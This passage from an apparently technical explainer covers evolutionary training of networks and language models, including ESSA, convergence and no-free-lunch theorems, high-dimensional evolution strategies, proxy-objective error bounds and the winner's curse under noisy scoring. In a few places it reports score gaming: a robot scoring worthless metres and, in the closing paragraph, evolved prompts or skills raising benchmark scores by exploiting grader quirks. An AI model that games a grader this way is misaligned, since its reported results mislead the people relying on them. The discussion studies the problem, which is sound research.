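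The extra level is still useful when F is easier to get right than r. Checking whether a robot crossed a crowd without hitting anyone is simpler than deciding how much each centimetre of clearance should be worth at every step. The outer score can also be slow or expensive, because the program uses it only once per training run. People could watch and rate the 80 or so candidates in a search like R2E's. REvolve, a system that Chang and colleagues compared with R2E, originally used human feedback, although they replaced that feedback with automatic scores for their tests. Human ratings would stop the regress at the people whose wishes the score is meant to represent, but people can miss things too, and they could not rate the 1.28 million training runs behind an evolved loss function or every answer that a language model writes during training.

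### Evolving a language model against a reward model

A reward model predicts how people would judge an answer, so it can score every answer without a human rater. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to train language models against two reward models and against automatic checks on mathematics and instruction-following. Like other work that applies CMA-ES to language models, it searched over only a small set of numbers.

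The method starts from a model that has already learned from example answers through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which contain far fewer numbers. ESSA then factorises each thin matrix by *singular value decomposition*:

A = UΣVᵀ.

U and V hold a set of directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the *singular values*, which determine how strongly A acts along each direction. The search changes only the singular values of A and B, so it can strengthen or weaken the directions the model learned from examples, but it can't add new ones.

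A seven-billion-weight Qwen model has 28 layers, with four attention matrices per layer. Each attention matrix has two thin matrices of rank 8, and each thin matrix has eight singular values, for a total of 1,792. The covariance matrix for CMA-ES then has about 1.6 million distinct entries, which is manageable.

The table compares ESSA with methods that use backpropagation. Online DPO learns from comparisons between pairs of the model's own answers. The first three trained methods adjusted only LoRA matrices, and the last adjusted all the weights and skipped the initial training on examples. The mathematics results are for Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-following results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

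| Method | Primary-school mathematics (%) | Instruction-following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on examples only | 72.3 | 45.1 |
| Online DPO | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 79.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO on LoRA matrices | 82.3 | 48.3 |
| ESSA | 86.7 | 55.5 |
| GRPO on all weights | 87.0 | 69.2 |

ESSA scored well above LoRA-based GRPO on both mathematics and instruction following. It was about level with full GRPO on mathematics but much worse at following instructions. Its mathematics lead over LoRA-based GRPO depends on the configuration. In a separate comparison with rank 8, ESSA scored 85.3% and GRPO 84.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

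Korotyshova and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. GRPO did poorly when restricted to the same singular values, scoring at most 51.0% on a harder set of mathematics problems, while ESSA reached 72.3% even with matrices of rank 2. CMA-ES was not essential. A plain evolution strategy, with noise of equal size in every direction, scored 89.3% on the easier set and 73.6% on the harder one, against 86.7% and 70.6% for CMA-ES in the same setting. Even random search reached 84.2% on the easier set. The small search space and the use of a population seem to matter more than the learned shape of the noise, although the experiments don't show why gradient methods struggle in that space.

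ESSA usually needs more scored answers than GRPO. In the runs behind the table, it used 489,600 on mathematics, compared with 184,320 for LoRA-based GRPO, and 1,764,000 on instruction-following, compared with 122,880. In the rank-8 comparison, the two methods used almost equal numbers. The extra answers take less time than one might expect from these totals, because many machines can generate them in parallel and ESSA needs no backward pass. With 128 graphics processors and a 32-billion-weight model, ESSA reached a set mathematics score 7.8 times as fast as LoRA-based GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues did not tune GRPO's batch size for that many processors, so a better configuration might narrow the gap.

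Those timings used a rule that checks the final answer, and the check took only 0.3% of the time in each ESSA step. A reward model takes longer to score an answer, so the extra evaluations could reduce or cancel the speed advantage. With more evaluations, the search also uses the reward model's predictions more often, including any that are wrong.

The experiments with reward models give less clear evidence of improvement than those with automatic checks. On prompts about general helpfulness, ESSA and LoRA-based GRPO both raised the predicted rating, and their answers grew longer by 19% and 15% respectively. On prompts about safety and helpfulness, ESSA got a higher predicted rating than GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, compare the two models' answers to new prompts. It preferred each model in 12% of cases and judged the other 76%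 to be ties. So many ties may mean that GPT-4o missed small differences, but its comparison did not reproduce ESSA's advantage in predicted rating.

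## What the theorems guarantee

A theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions, so it might offer firmer grounds for trusting an evolutionary method than experiments such as those with ESSA, which cover particular models, tasks and settings. Researchers have proved results about whether a search eventually finds the best solution, how search methods compare over all possible problems, what an evolution strategy's updates estimate, and how the resources needed for training grow with the size of the network.

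### Finding the best solution eventually

Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that, under two conditions, a genetic algorithm on fixed-length bit strings finds the best string with probability tending to one as the number of generations grows. Mutation must be able to turn any string into any other in a single step, and the algorithm must never discard the best string it has found.

Suppose mutation flips each of a string's n bits independently with probability p, where p is above zero and no more than a half. The chance of turning one given string into another is at least pⁿ, which is tiny but positive. The chance that t generations in a row all miss the best string is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. Once the best string appears, elitism keeps it. Rudolph also showed that the standard genetic algorithm of the time, which had no elitism, does not converge, because it keeps finding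 the best string and losing it.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the search takes. A *needle-in-a-haystack* function, for example, scores 1 for a single secret n-bit string and 0 for every other. Each miss rules out one string and gives no other information about the secret one. If the secret string is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ possibilities, an algorithm that never repeats a guess needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 evaluations on average. At a billion evaluations a second, that takes half a millisecond for 20 bits, 18 years for 60 bits and 20 trillion years for 100 bits.

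The score can instead be the number of bits that match the secret string. Suppose the search keeps one parent, creates one offspring by flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and retains the better of the two. When k bits are wrong, a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else with probability at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the expected wait for an improvement is at most en/k generations. Adding these waits from k = n down to k = 1 gives an expected total of at most about 1,410 evaluations for 100 bits. Rudolph's conclusion is the same for both functions, although the search needs about a thousand evaluations for this one and more than 10²⁹ for the earlier one.

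A computer stores weights as bits, so the theorem can apply to networks. The walking robot's 140 weights, at 32 bits each, form a string of 4,480 bits. But the methods used in practice don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues comes closest, since it copies its best network unchanged and adds normal noise to every weight. However, it picked that network from noisy scores, so it could discard the true best one by chance. Its mutations were also too small to reach every network in one step. With σ = 0.002, changing one weight by 0.1 requires a draw 50 standard deviations from the mean. This has a positive probability in theory, about one in 10⁵⁴⁵, but a computer's random number generator never produces such a draw. The theorem doesn't cover the evolution strategies used on language models, because they discard every perturbed network after each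 update.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no free lunch* theorems for optimisation. They considered a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function that assigns a score to each candidate. If all these functions are equally likely, any two algorithms that never evaluate the same candidate twice have the same chance of producing any particular sequence of scores in their first m evaluations. The best score found in those evaluations is therefore the same on average for evolution, random search or an algorithm that moves towards worse scores.

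An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. One algorithm always tries A and then B. It finds a 1 within two evaluations on six of the eight functions, missing only the two where A and B both score 0. Another algorithm tries A, then tries B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0. It also finds a 1 on six functions, the four where A scores 1 and the two where A scores 0 but C scores 1. Using A's score to choose the next candidate doesn't help, because across all eight functions A's score is unrelated to the scores of B and C.

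The functions that engineers care about are far from a fair sample of all functions. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so a complete list of their scores, each 0 or 1, takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ computer programs are at most a million bits long, so such programs can generate fewer than one in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ of the possible lists. Nearly every function in Wolpert and Macready's average is therefore a random table with no useful pattern. A robot simulator, by contrast, is a fairly short program, and robots controlled by networks with almost the same weights usually walk almost the same distance, which is the kind of regularity that search methods exploit.

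Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 which smaller sets of functions have the same property. The algorithms tie on average over a set exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another function in the set. The needle functions meet this condition, because moving the single 1 to a different string gives another needle function, so no algorithm can beat plain enumeration on average over them. The functions that count matching bits don't meet it, because a shuffle would scatter the high scores. On those functions, simple mutation is far faster than enumeration.

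The theorem shows that no search method is best for every problem. Any advantage must come from how well the method suits the functions it searches. But the theorem doesn't imply that two methods perform equally on a given task, and it doesn't help in choosing between an evolution strategy and GRPO for arithmetic puzzles.

### The slope of a different function

The basic guarantee for evolution strategies concerns a single update. Ba and colleagues state that the raw estimate is *unbiased* for the gradient of the smoothed objective F_σ, meaning that its average over all possible draws of noise equals that gradient exactly. The guarantee does not extend to the gradient of F itself, and F_σ can have its maximum at a different point from F.

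Suppose F has a single weight and two bell-shaped peaks, one of height 10 and width 0.1 at θ = 0, and one of height 6 and width 1 at θ = 5. Averaging over noise of scale σ turns a peak of height A and width w into one of height

A · w / √(w² + σ²).

With σ = 1, the tall peak shrinks to 1.0 and the broad one to 4.2. An evolution strategy with perfect estimates would climb towards θ = 5, although the best score is at θ = 0. Designers may prefer the broad peak even though it isn't the maximum of the function they supplied, because a network there keeps working when its weights change slightly.

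Reducing σ brings F_σ closer to F, but it can make training worse. Dailey and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles with three noise scales. Training progressed much further with σ = 0.001 than with 0.0001 or 0.00025, even though almost no perturbed copies scored above their parent at 0.001 and some did at the smaller scales. They traced this to jitter in the model's accuracy, which goes up and down along a line through weight space over distances much shorter than σ. When the copies are close together, this jitter hides the differences between good and bad directions.

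Unbiasedness also describes the average over many draws, but a program computes each step from only one population. Most current programs z-score the fitness values, which removes the exact guarantee. The uphill part of a step then averages about α, however steep the slope is.

### The price of many dimensions

The number of weights affects both how far a single step can stray and how many steps a method may need. In 2017, Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved a bound for methods that use only function values along random directions. On convex problems, these methods usually need at most d times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where d is the number of weights. A minimisation problem is convex if a straight line between any two points on the function's graph never passes below the graph, which makes every local minimum global. If a gradient method takes 500 steps with seven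 billion weights, the bound is 3.5 trillion steps. A particular problem may need far fewer, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

The penalty is easiest to see when F is linear, with gradient g. Split each noise vector εᵢ into a component uᵢ along g and a remainder at right angles to it. Only uᵢ affects the score, since

F(θ + σεᵢ) = F(θ) + σ‖g‖uᵢ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The z-score is therefore approximately uᵢ, and the estimated direction is the average of uᵢεᵢ over the N copies. This has two parts:

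- Along g, it is the average of uᵢ², which is 1 in expectation.
- In each of the d − 1 directions at right angles to g, it is an average of N products of unrelated random numbers. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1/N, so the expected squared length over all these directions is (d − 1)/N.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the useful part divided by the total length:

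cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + d/N).

| Network | Weights, d | Population, N | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 140 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Atari-sized network | 4 million | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| Language model | 7 billion | 30 | 0.00007 |
| Language model | 7 billion | 1,048,576 | 0.012 |

The cosine is 1 when the step points in the same direction as the gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. With 30 copies of the language model, the angle between them is within 0.004 degrees of a right angle. For each unit the step moves along the gradient, it moves about 15,000 units perpendicular to it.

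Noise in the scores makes this worse. Hoy and colleagues calculate the expected share of the squared movement that lies along the gradient as

(1 + (N + 1)s) / (d + (N + 1)s),

where s is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from the slope and not from luck. For the same model and population, the share is about 4.6 parts in a billion when s = 1 and 0.6 parts in a billion when s = 0.1. Raising it to one half would take a population of billions.

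### Why sideways movement may cost little

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless trained models of this size successfully with 30 copies, which is compatible with the formula for the cosine. On a linear function, movement perpendicular to the gradient leaves the score unchanged, so an evolution strategy gains as much per step as a gradient method with step length α.

Real landscapes curve downwards, and then sideways movement costs something. Dailey and colleagues add curvature to the calculation. If C is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, the expected gain from a step is roughly

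α‖g‖ − α²C/2N,

leaving out jitter and the small reduction that curvature causes in the first term. The number of weights does not appear. It matters only through C, which depends on how many directions curve and how sharply.

With a slope of 1, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, the first term is 0.0005. If 100 directions each have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, the penalty is a negligible 0.0000004. If all seven billion directions have a curvature of 1, the penalty is 29, and training fails at once. So the method can work in billions of dimensions if nearly all of them are flat.

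The formula also implies that enlarging the population should help only until the penalty becomes small. Dailey and colleagues tested this by drawing 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes, starting from saved stages of a Sudoku run. The average gain rose with the population and levelled off at around 30 copies, while the length of the update kept shrinking. A 60,000-weight image classifier behaved the same way.

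They also tested whether averaging matters by replacing it with a step towards the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the length of a normal update. Training still improved, but not as much. One reason, from the linear calculation, is that the best of 30 random directions has an average uphill component of about 2.04 in a vector of length √d, so its cosine with the uphill direction is 0.000024. The average over all 30 copies is about 2.7 times better aligned.

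### Evidence on the number of directions that matter

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that fine-tuning landscapes are like this, with curvature confined to a few directions. A summary with the same title from Cognizant (2026), where two of them work, adds that larger models have a lower effective dimension and that 30 to 40 samples are enough. Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen co-authored the proposal, the original study with 30 copies, and Dailey and colleagues' analysis, so evidence from other groups is particularly useful.

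Some of the evidence supports the proposal. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) tested three gradient-free methods on medium-sized language models, using two tasks in which the model judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Aghajanyan and colleagues had already measured the *intrinsic dimension* of these tasks, roughly the smallest number of random directions in which training can still reach nearly full performance. All three methods needed fewer iterations to match gradient descent where the intrinsic dimension was lower, in some cases even though the model had more weights. But models with low intrinsic dimension also tend to be larger and better pre-trained, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller populations, the opposite of what one would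 expect from the ratio d/N alone.

Hoy and colleagues' measurements fit too, but they are less decisive than they first appear. Over 500 updates, the squared distance that two models moved grew linearly, at 96.4% and 102.4% of the rate for a completely flat landscape. Strong curvature would have pulled the weights back and made the growth level off. Growth did level off in one small group of weights, which rescale signals between layers. In the Llama model, most of these had covered 90% of their final squared distance by about update 130, compared with update 450 for linear growth. But a curvature too weak to pull any single weight back within 500 updates could still add up to a large C over four billion weights, and a hundred strongly curved directions would be too few to show in the total.

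They also measured the cosine between the overall weight changes made by the evolution strategy and by GRPO, which was between 0.0001 and 0.0003. If r directions matter, their theory predicts a cosine of about √(r/d), and r = 100 gives 0.00016. However, they chose r = 100 because it fitted the measurements, and they left an independent estimate of r to future work.

In Dailey and colleagues' model, if the average offspring scores k standard deviations below its parent, the curvature must effectively extend over at least 2k² directions, though this reasoning sets no upper limit. Late in Sudoku training, the drop was several standard deviations. A drop of three would require at least 18 directions.

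*Hyper-ES* (2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It shows that, with any realistic population, most of the update is at right angles to the useful direction, and it describes direct evolution strategies as "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models. The geometry is consistent with the cosine formula, but the angle alone can't settle the disagreement about whether sideways movement does harm. Qiu and colleagues' results count against "ineffective" as a general description, while the gradual loss of other abilities in some experiments gives "unstable" more support. *Hyper-ES* instead searches a smaller space that still contains the useful directions. ESSA similarly adjusts 1,792 singular values, for which a population of 30 would give a cosine of 0.13.

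The population size that works is also an imperfect measure of dimension. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had fine-tuned language models with a single mirrored pair of perturbations when the score was a smooth loss, whereas right-or-wrong scores seemed to need about 30 copies. With coarse scores, a small population may contain no informative differences. Z-scoring makes this worse because, with only two copies, it turns any difference in scores, however trivial, into +1 and −1.

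No theorem yet uses low effective dimension to give a guarantee for a particular language model. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026), a survey, notes that the proven convergence rates of gradient-free methods still depend strongly on the total number of weights. Proving a better rate would require assuming low effective dimension, and the current evidence for it comes from a limited set of models and tasks.

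### Noise in the weights or noise in the actions

Policy gradients explore by varying the actions instead of the weights. *Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2018) compares how much experience the two approaches should need. Its simple analysis favours varying the actions when the network needs more than p × H weights, where p is the number of dimensions in each action and H is the *horizon*, the number of actions in an episode. Tests of simple exploration methods on several toy problems agreed with this.

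The walking robot has four motors and takes 1,000 actions per episode, so p × H is 4,000. Its network has 140 weights, so the rule favours adding noise to the weights. For a network of 167,000 weights, the rule would favour adding noise to the actions.

Their later analysis, *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019), gives upper bounds on the experience needed. Leaving out constant factors, these are

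d²/ε³ for noise in the weights, and p²H⁴/ε⁴ for noise in the actions,

where ε is a tolerance for how close to zero the slope must be at the end. Doubling the number of weights makes the first bound four times as large and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the horizon makes the second 16 times as large and leaves the first unchanged.

These bounds cannot rank the methods precisely. They are equal at d = pH²/√ε, which is about 13 million weights for the walking robot with ε = 0.1, while the 2018 rule puts the crossover at 4,000. The two analyses therefore disagree widely on where one method overtakes the other, although they agree on which quantities matter for each. An upper bound also only limits how slow a method can be, so the method with the higher bound may still be faster.

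The 2019 bounds apply to reaching a *stationary point*, where the slope is close to zero. Such a point could be the best solution, a minor local peak or a plateau. A robot that falls over immediately, and would still do so after any small change to its weights, is already at one.

Applied loosely to language models, the 2018 rule strongly favours GRPO. Even if each of roughly 150,000 possible word-pieces counted as a separate dimension of the action, p × H for an answer of 1,000 word-pieces would be 150 million, far below seven billion weights. In practice the two methods have often performed about equally. Low effective dimension could explain this too, since the rule would favour noise in the weights if only a few hundred directions mattered. But Vemula and colleagues didn't design their analysis for language models, so the calculation is only suggestive.

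### From the fitness function to the intended objective

All these results take the fitness function F as given. They don't involve the intended objective U, so they don't limit how far apart F and U can be. The lunging robot outscores the steady walker, by 10 metres to 8.5, only because its score includes 3 worthless metres. If these were the only two designs, Rudolph's theorem would guarantee that the search eventually chose the lunging robot, and a stronger theorem about speed would guarantee only that it did so sooner.

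A guarantee about U needs an assumption about the error, e(θ) = F(θ) − U(θ). Suppose that, for every network the search can reach, the error lies within a range of width w. Let θ̂ be the network with the highest F and θ* the one with the highest U. Since F(θ̂) is at least F(θ*),

U(θ̂) = F(θ̂) − e(θ̂) ≥ F(θ*) − e(θ̂) = U(θ*) + e(θ*) − e(θ̂) ≥ U(θ*) − w.

The designers then lose at most w by optimising F instead of U. For the two robots the errors are 3 and 0, so w is 3 metres, and the actual loss is 1.5. If the search falls short of the best F by some amount, the maximum loss grows by that amount.

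The range has to cover every reachable network, and a small average error is not enough. If one network in a million scored 50 metres too high and the rest had no error, the average error would be 0.00005 metres. Yet the search might well select that network because of its high score.

Designers could instead assume that the error changes slowly, by at most L per unit of distance the weights move from the original model. If the search stays within distance D, the width w is at most 2LD. Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategy moved the weights about 87 times as far as GRPO in the first training stage, so the same L would give it a bound about 87 times looser. This comparison is crude because most of the extra movement hardly affected the training score, but movement that leaves F unchanged can still change U, and therefore the error. Designers cannot determine w or L from fitness scores alone.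 They would need to measure U separately on networks that the search reaches, and have a reason to believe that the unmeasured ones are no worse.

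## Fitness scores that mislead without being gamed

A search can go wrong even when F(θ) equals U(θ) for every network, so that the score contains no error to exploit. The program can only estimate F from noisy evaluations, so chance may decide which networks look best. Even without noise, the small changes that raise the score may lead the search away from the best networks. Extra evaluations reduce the effect of noise but don't solve this second problem.

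### The winner's curse

Suppose 100 networks are equally good, and a single evaluation has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The program evaluates each network once and picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected network's score exceeds its true quality by about 2.51 × 5 = 12.5 points on average. Averaging 25 evaluations of each network cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1 point and the average excess to 2.5 points.

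Real candidates differ in quality. If their true qualities have a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the scores is 4 + 25 = 29, where 25 is the variance of the noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5.39, and the best of 100 appears to lead the average by 2.51 × 5.39 = 13.5 points. True quality accounts for only 4/29 of the variance and, on average, the same fraction of any lead, so the real gain is 13.5 × 4/29, or about 1.9 points.

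| Evaluations per network | Total evaluations | Apparent lead of the winner | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 400 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 | 5.0 |

As the evaluations become more reliable, the apparent lead shrinks and the real gain grows. A team that compares runs by their best recorded score would prefer the top row.

Using the same 2,500 evaluations to test 2,500 different networks once each would give a real gain of only about 2.6 points. Testing more networks raises the chance of including a very good one, but also the chance that a mediocre one gets an exceptionally lucky score.

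### What each method does with a lucky score

A genetic algorithm that makes the winner its only parent gains 1.9 points, or 37% of the 5.0 it would have gained with perfect scores. In an evolution strategy, noise also shrinks the uphill part of each step to 37% (2/5.39) of its noise-free length, if the score is roughly linear in the perturbations and the program z-scores it.

The genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy treat a lucky score differently. The genetic algorithm copies every mutation of the lucky network into the next generation. In an evolution strategy with 100 copies, a copy with a z-score of 2.5 adds its perturbation to the sum with a weight of 2.5/100, and the program then discards the copy and its score. Luck in the other copies' scores shifts the sum in unrelated directions, so these errors partly cancel. If researchers later pick the best of many checkpoints by a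 noisy score, the winning score again tends to be too high.

Elitism can also preserve an inflated score. Suppose the elite's stored score is 12.5 points above its true quality, and the program never measures it again. A challenger that is truly 5 points better then needs more than 7.5 points of favorable noise to win, which happens 7% of the time. If the program evaluated both networks afresh, the challenger would win 76% of the time.

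The best recorded score also rises when the networks are not improving. If all the networks are equally good and the noise is 5 points, the best recorded score is on average 12.5 points too high after 100 networks, 16.2 after 1,000 and 19.3 after 10,000. On a graph of the best score so far, this looks like steady but slowing progress.

### Re-evaluation and its cost

The usual remedy is to score promising networks again, as Such and colleagues did before choosing their elite. In *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021) use a similar rule throughout the search. Their program keeps a champion network and scores it again in every generation, so its average score becomes steadily more reliable. If a new network's single score beats that average, the program evaluates the new network at least as many times as the champion, and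 replaces the champion only if the new network's average is higher.

Retesting only the networks that beat the champion on their first try saves evaluations when most new networks are clearly worse than the champion. When they are about equally good, roughly half will beat an accurately measured champion on a single try, and each of those must then be tested many more times. Re-evaluation therefore takes the most evaluations when the differences are small, which is also when it is most needed.

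Prellberg and Kramer (2018), in *Limited Evaluation Evolutionary Optimization of Large Neural Networks*, tested remedies that need less computation. They used a genetic algorithm to train a 92,000-weight network to recognise handwritten digits, and scored each generation on a small random batch of images. All networks in a generation were scored on the same batch, so the error in their scores came from the choice of images and changed every generation. Smaller batches led to lower final accuracy, and running the search for longer did not make up the loss. Larger populations helped. Weaker selection, such as drawing parents from the top 20% instead of the top 10%, also helped, because a good network that scores badly by chance is then less likely to be discarded.

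They also tried *fitness inheritance*, which mixes a parent's score into its offspring's score to average over more batches. It had no effect or made the result worse. One likely reason is that siblings inherit the same amount from their shared parent, so the inherited part doesn't help rank them. After they applied the lessons from these tests, the algorithm reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 98% for the same network trained by gradient descent.

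Skipping re-evaluation distorts reported results as well as the search. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved pipelines in which small language models write and repair code, and found that scoring each pipeline only once inflated results by 5–7%. The best evolved pipeline solved an average of 98.2 of 164 problems over five fresh runs, and a simple hand-built loop solved 94.0. Both scores varied by about three problems from run to run, and McAndrews does not claim a clear improvement.

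### A theorem in favour of ignoring noise

Theorists usually assume that an algorithm re-evaluates the parent for every comparison with an offspring. Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that re-evaluation can do serious harm. Their algorithm keeps one parent, a string of n bits. In each iteration it flips one random bit to make an offspring, which replaces the parent if its score is at least as high. The score, called LeadingOnes, is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101 scores 3. With probability q, noise flips one random bit in the copy being scored, but not in the string itself.

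If the algorithm keeps the parent's first score, the expected number of iterations until it finds the best string and scores it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q)).

For 100 bits and noise in one evaluation out of ten, this is about 13,600 iterations, compared with 10,000 when q = 0. Dirk Sudholt showed earlier that with re-evaluation, the same algorithm's running time grows faster than any power of n unless the noise rate is at most of the order of (log n)/n², or around 0.0005 for 100 bits.

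Rescoring a parent can lose progress because noise can make its score too low. Take a parent whose string begins with 60 ones. When the program scores it again, noise flips one of those ones with probability 0.6q, and the measured score may drop to 20. If an offspring with a true score of 45 then replaces the parent, the search loses 15 bits of progress. Keeping the original score of 60 prevents this. A first score can also be too high, but only if noise flips exactly the first zero, which has a probability of q/n. The search recovers when a mutation flips the same bit, because the string's true score then matches the recorded one. That takes at most about n/(1 − q) iterations on average, or 111 in the example.

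The proof depends on this asymmetry. Antipov and Doerr extend it to noise and mutations that flip each bit independently, again with noise rates up to a constant, and they expect similar results on other standard test functions. They suggest the key condition is that mutation varies more than the noise does, so that a truly better offspring soon matches an inflated score. They also mention an older analysis in which a different method, modelled on ant colonies, fails on routes with random travel times unless it re-evaluates.

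Noise in network scores is often closer to normally distributed, so half of all errors raise the score, and a genetic algorithm that picks the highest of hundreds of scores tends to pick an inflated one. The stored-elite example, in which the better challenger won 7% of the time instead of 76%, shows how much harm skipping re-evaluation can do. The theorem therefore refutes the general rule that a noisy search must re-evaluate, but it doesn't justify keeping the elite of a large population without re-evaluating it.

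### Scores that tie

Noise hides differences between scores, and a right-or-wrong reward can remove them altogether. Suppose an evolution strategy evaluates a mirrored pair of perturbed language models on a batch of problems, and each model earns one point per correct answer. If both get the same number right, the difference between their scores is zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the update.

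*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Sung Cho and Gyubin Han, gives a formula for how often this happens. If p is the model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' successes on the same problem, the difference in the number of correct answers has variance 2Bp(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Treating it as normally distributed gives the chance of a tie:

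q ≈ 1/√(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)).

This q is unrelated to the noise rate in the theorem. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on primary-school mathematics, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424. With B = 16, the formula gives 0.186, and Cho and Han measured 0.190 over 200 pairs. Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, the formula was off by 0.020 on average.

With two independent pairs, the chance that both tie is 0.19², or 3.6%, so even this small a population nearly always provides some information when the model is right about half the time. Ties are much more common on harder tasks. If a model solves 1% of problems and the two copies succeed independently, 74% of pairs tie on a batch of 16, almost always because neither copy solved anything. Two pairs then provide no information in more than half of all updates, while 30 pairs nearly always provide some. If the noise cannot produce a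 copy that solves any problem, increasing the population does not help.

Right-or-wrong training with two pairs failed in Cho and Han's own tests, and ties were too rare to explain why. They trained three sizes of Qwen model on mathematics and on sorting questions by type. With z-scored differences, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations. With raw differences it never collapsed, and it rose in every combination except the smallest model on mathematics. Raw differences shrink as the signal fades, so the updates shrink too, whereas z-scoring keeps the updates full-sized.

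The comparison kept the learning rate fixed, so the size of the updates could also explain the result, and a smaller learning rate might have saved the z-scored runs as well. In the example above, a typical raw difference in accuracy is about 0.13, so the raw updates were several times smaller than the z-scored ones. If the learning rate already includes the factor 1/σ, as in Qiu and colleagues' method, the random-walk formula gives a drift of about 0.01 per weight for the z-scored runs, five times the estimate for the run in which Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting.

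Designers can avoid ties in fitness by scoring each model on the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which changes smoothly with the weights. This requires a known correct answer and access to the model's probabilities. It also optimises a different proxy, because a model can raise that probability without getting more answers right.

### Runs that improved only on paper

The largest test of noisy selection so far is *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven methods that evolve the text and code around a language model without changing its weights. In each, a language model proposes changes to a prompt, a document of instructions (a *skill*), a store of memories or the program that runs the agent. Most of the methods keep changes that score higher. Zeng, Lan and colleagues hypothesize that these searches stall because the scores are too noisy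 to identify good proposals, not because good proposals are missing.

The researchers ran the methods 1,030 times on six models and four benchmarks and evaluated the results repeatedly. This let them separate *evaluation noise*, the variation between repeated scores of one finished product, from *run-to-run variation*, the difference in true quality between the products of independent runs. For a single run scored once, the combined standard deviation was typically between 1.7 and 4.1 points. In the published papers they surveyed, a new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, confirming a lead of that size would typically take about 23 runs per method. With one run each, researchers would pick the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

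In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested selection directly by running an agent with each of 100 skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They applied various selection rules to only the first one or two runs per task, then used the remaining runs to determine which skills were better. Choosing by score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, compared with 62% for choosing between two networks in the worked example with true differences of 2 points and noise of 5. Language models that judged the full record of a run did no better than the scores. The remaining runs were also a noisy measure of which skill was better, since there were at most 14 per skill and task. That noise pulls the measured accuracy towards 50%, so the selectors may have had a slight ability that the test missed.

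The evidence that good proposals exist is also weaker than it looks. In another pool of 100 skills, the best one raised the success rate over ten tasks from an average of 49.2% to 57.5%. But each skill had only 160 runs, which leaves a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could appear up to 10 points ahead by chance. Zeng and colleagues did correct for this when they chose the best skill for each task separately, and found an improvement of 3.3 to 3.4 points beyond what identical skills would have shown. This gain is real, but small enough to be hard to detect in single runs.

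The winner's curse is clearest in their re-evaluation of complete searches. They rescored every intermediate product from eight runs each of two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, scoring it eight times per task where the search had scored it once. By the searches' own scores, performance had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The searches had used only 18 validation tasks, so one extra success was worth 5.6 points and the apparent gain amounted to fewer than two tasks.

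Some published gains are far too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks and found that a single added sentence usually reproduced most of the gain, often by fitting the answer to a quirk of the grader. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8 after the researchers repaired the graders. These errors are systematic, so repeated scoring doesn't remove them. Noise helps explain why the searches found such tricks, because it can hide a real improvement of two or three points but not a trick that raises the score on nearly every task.

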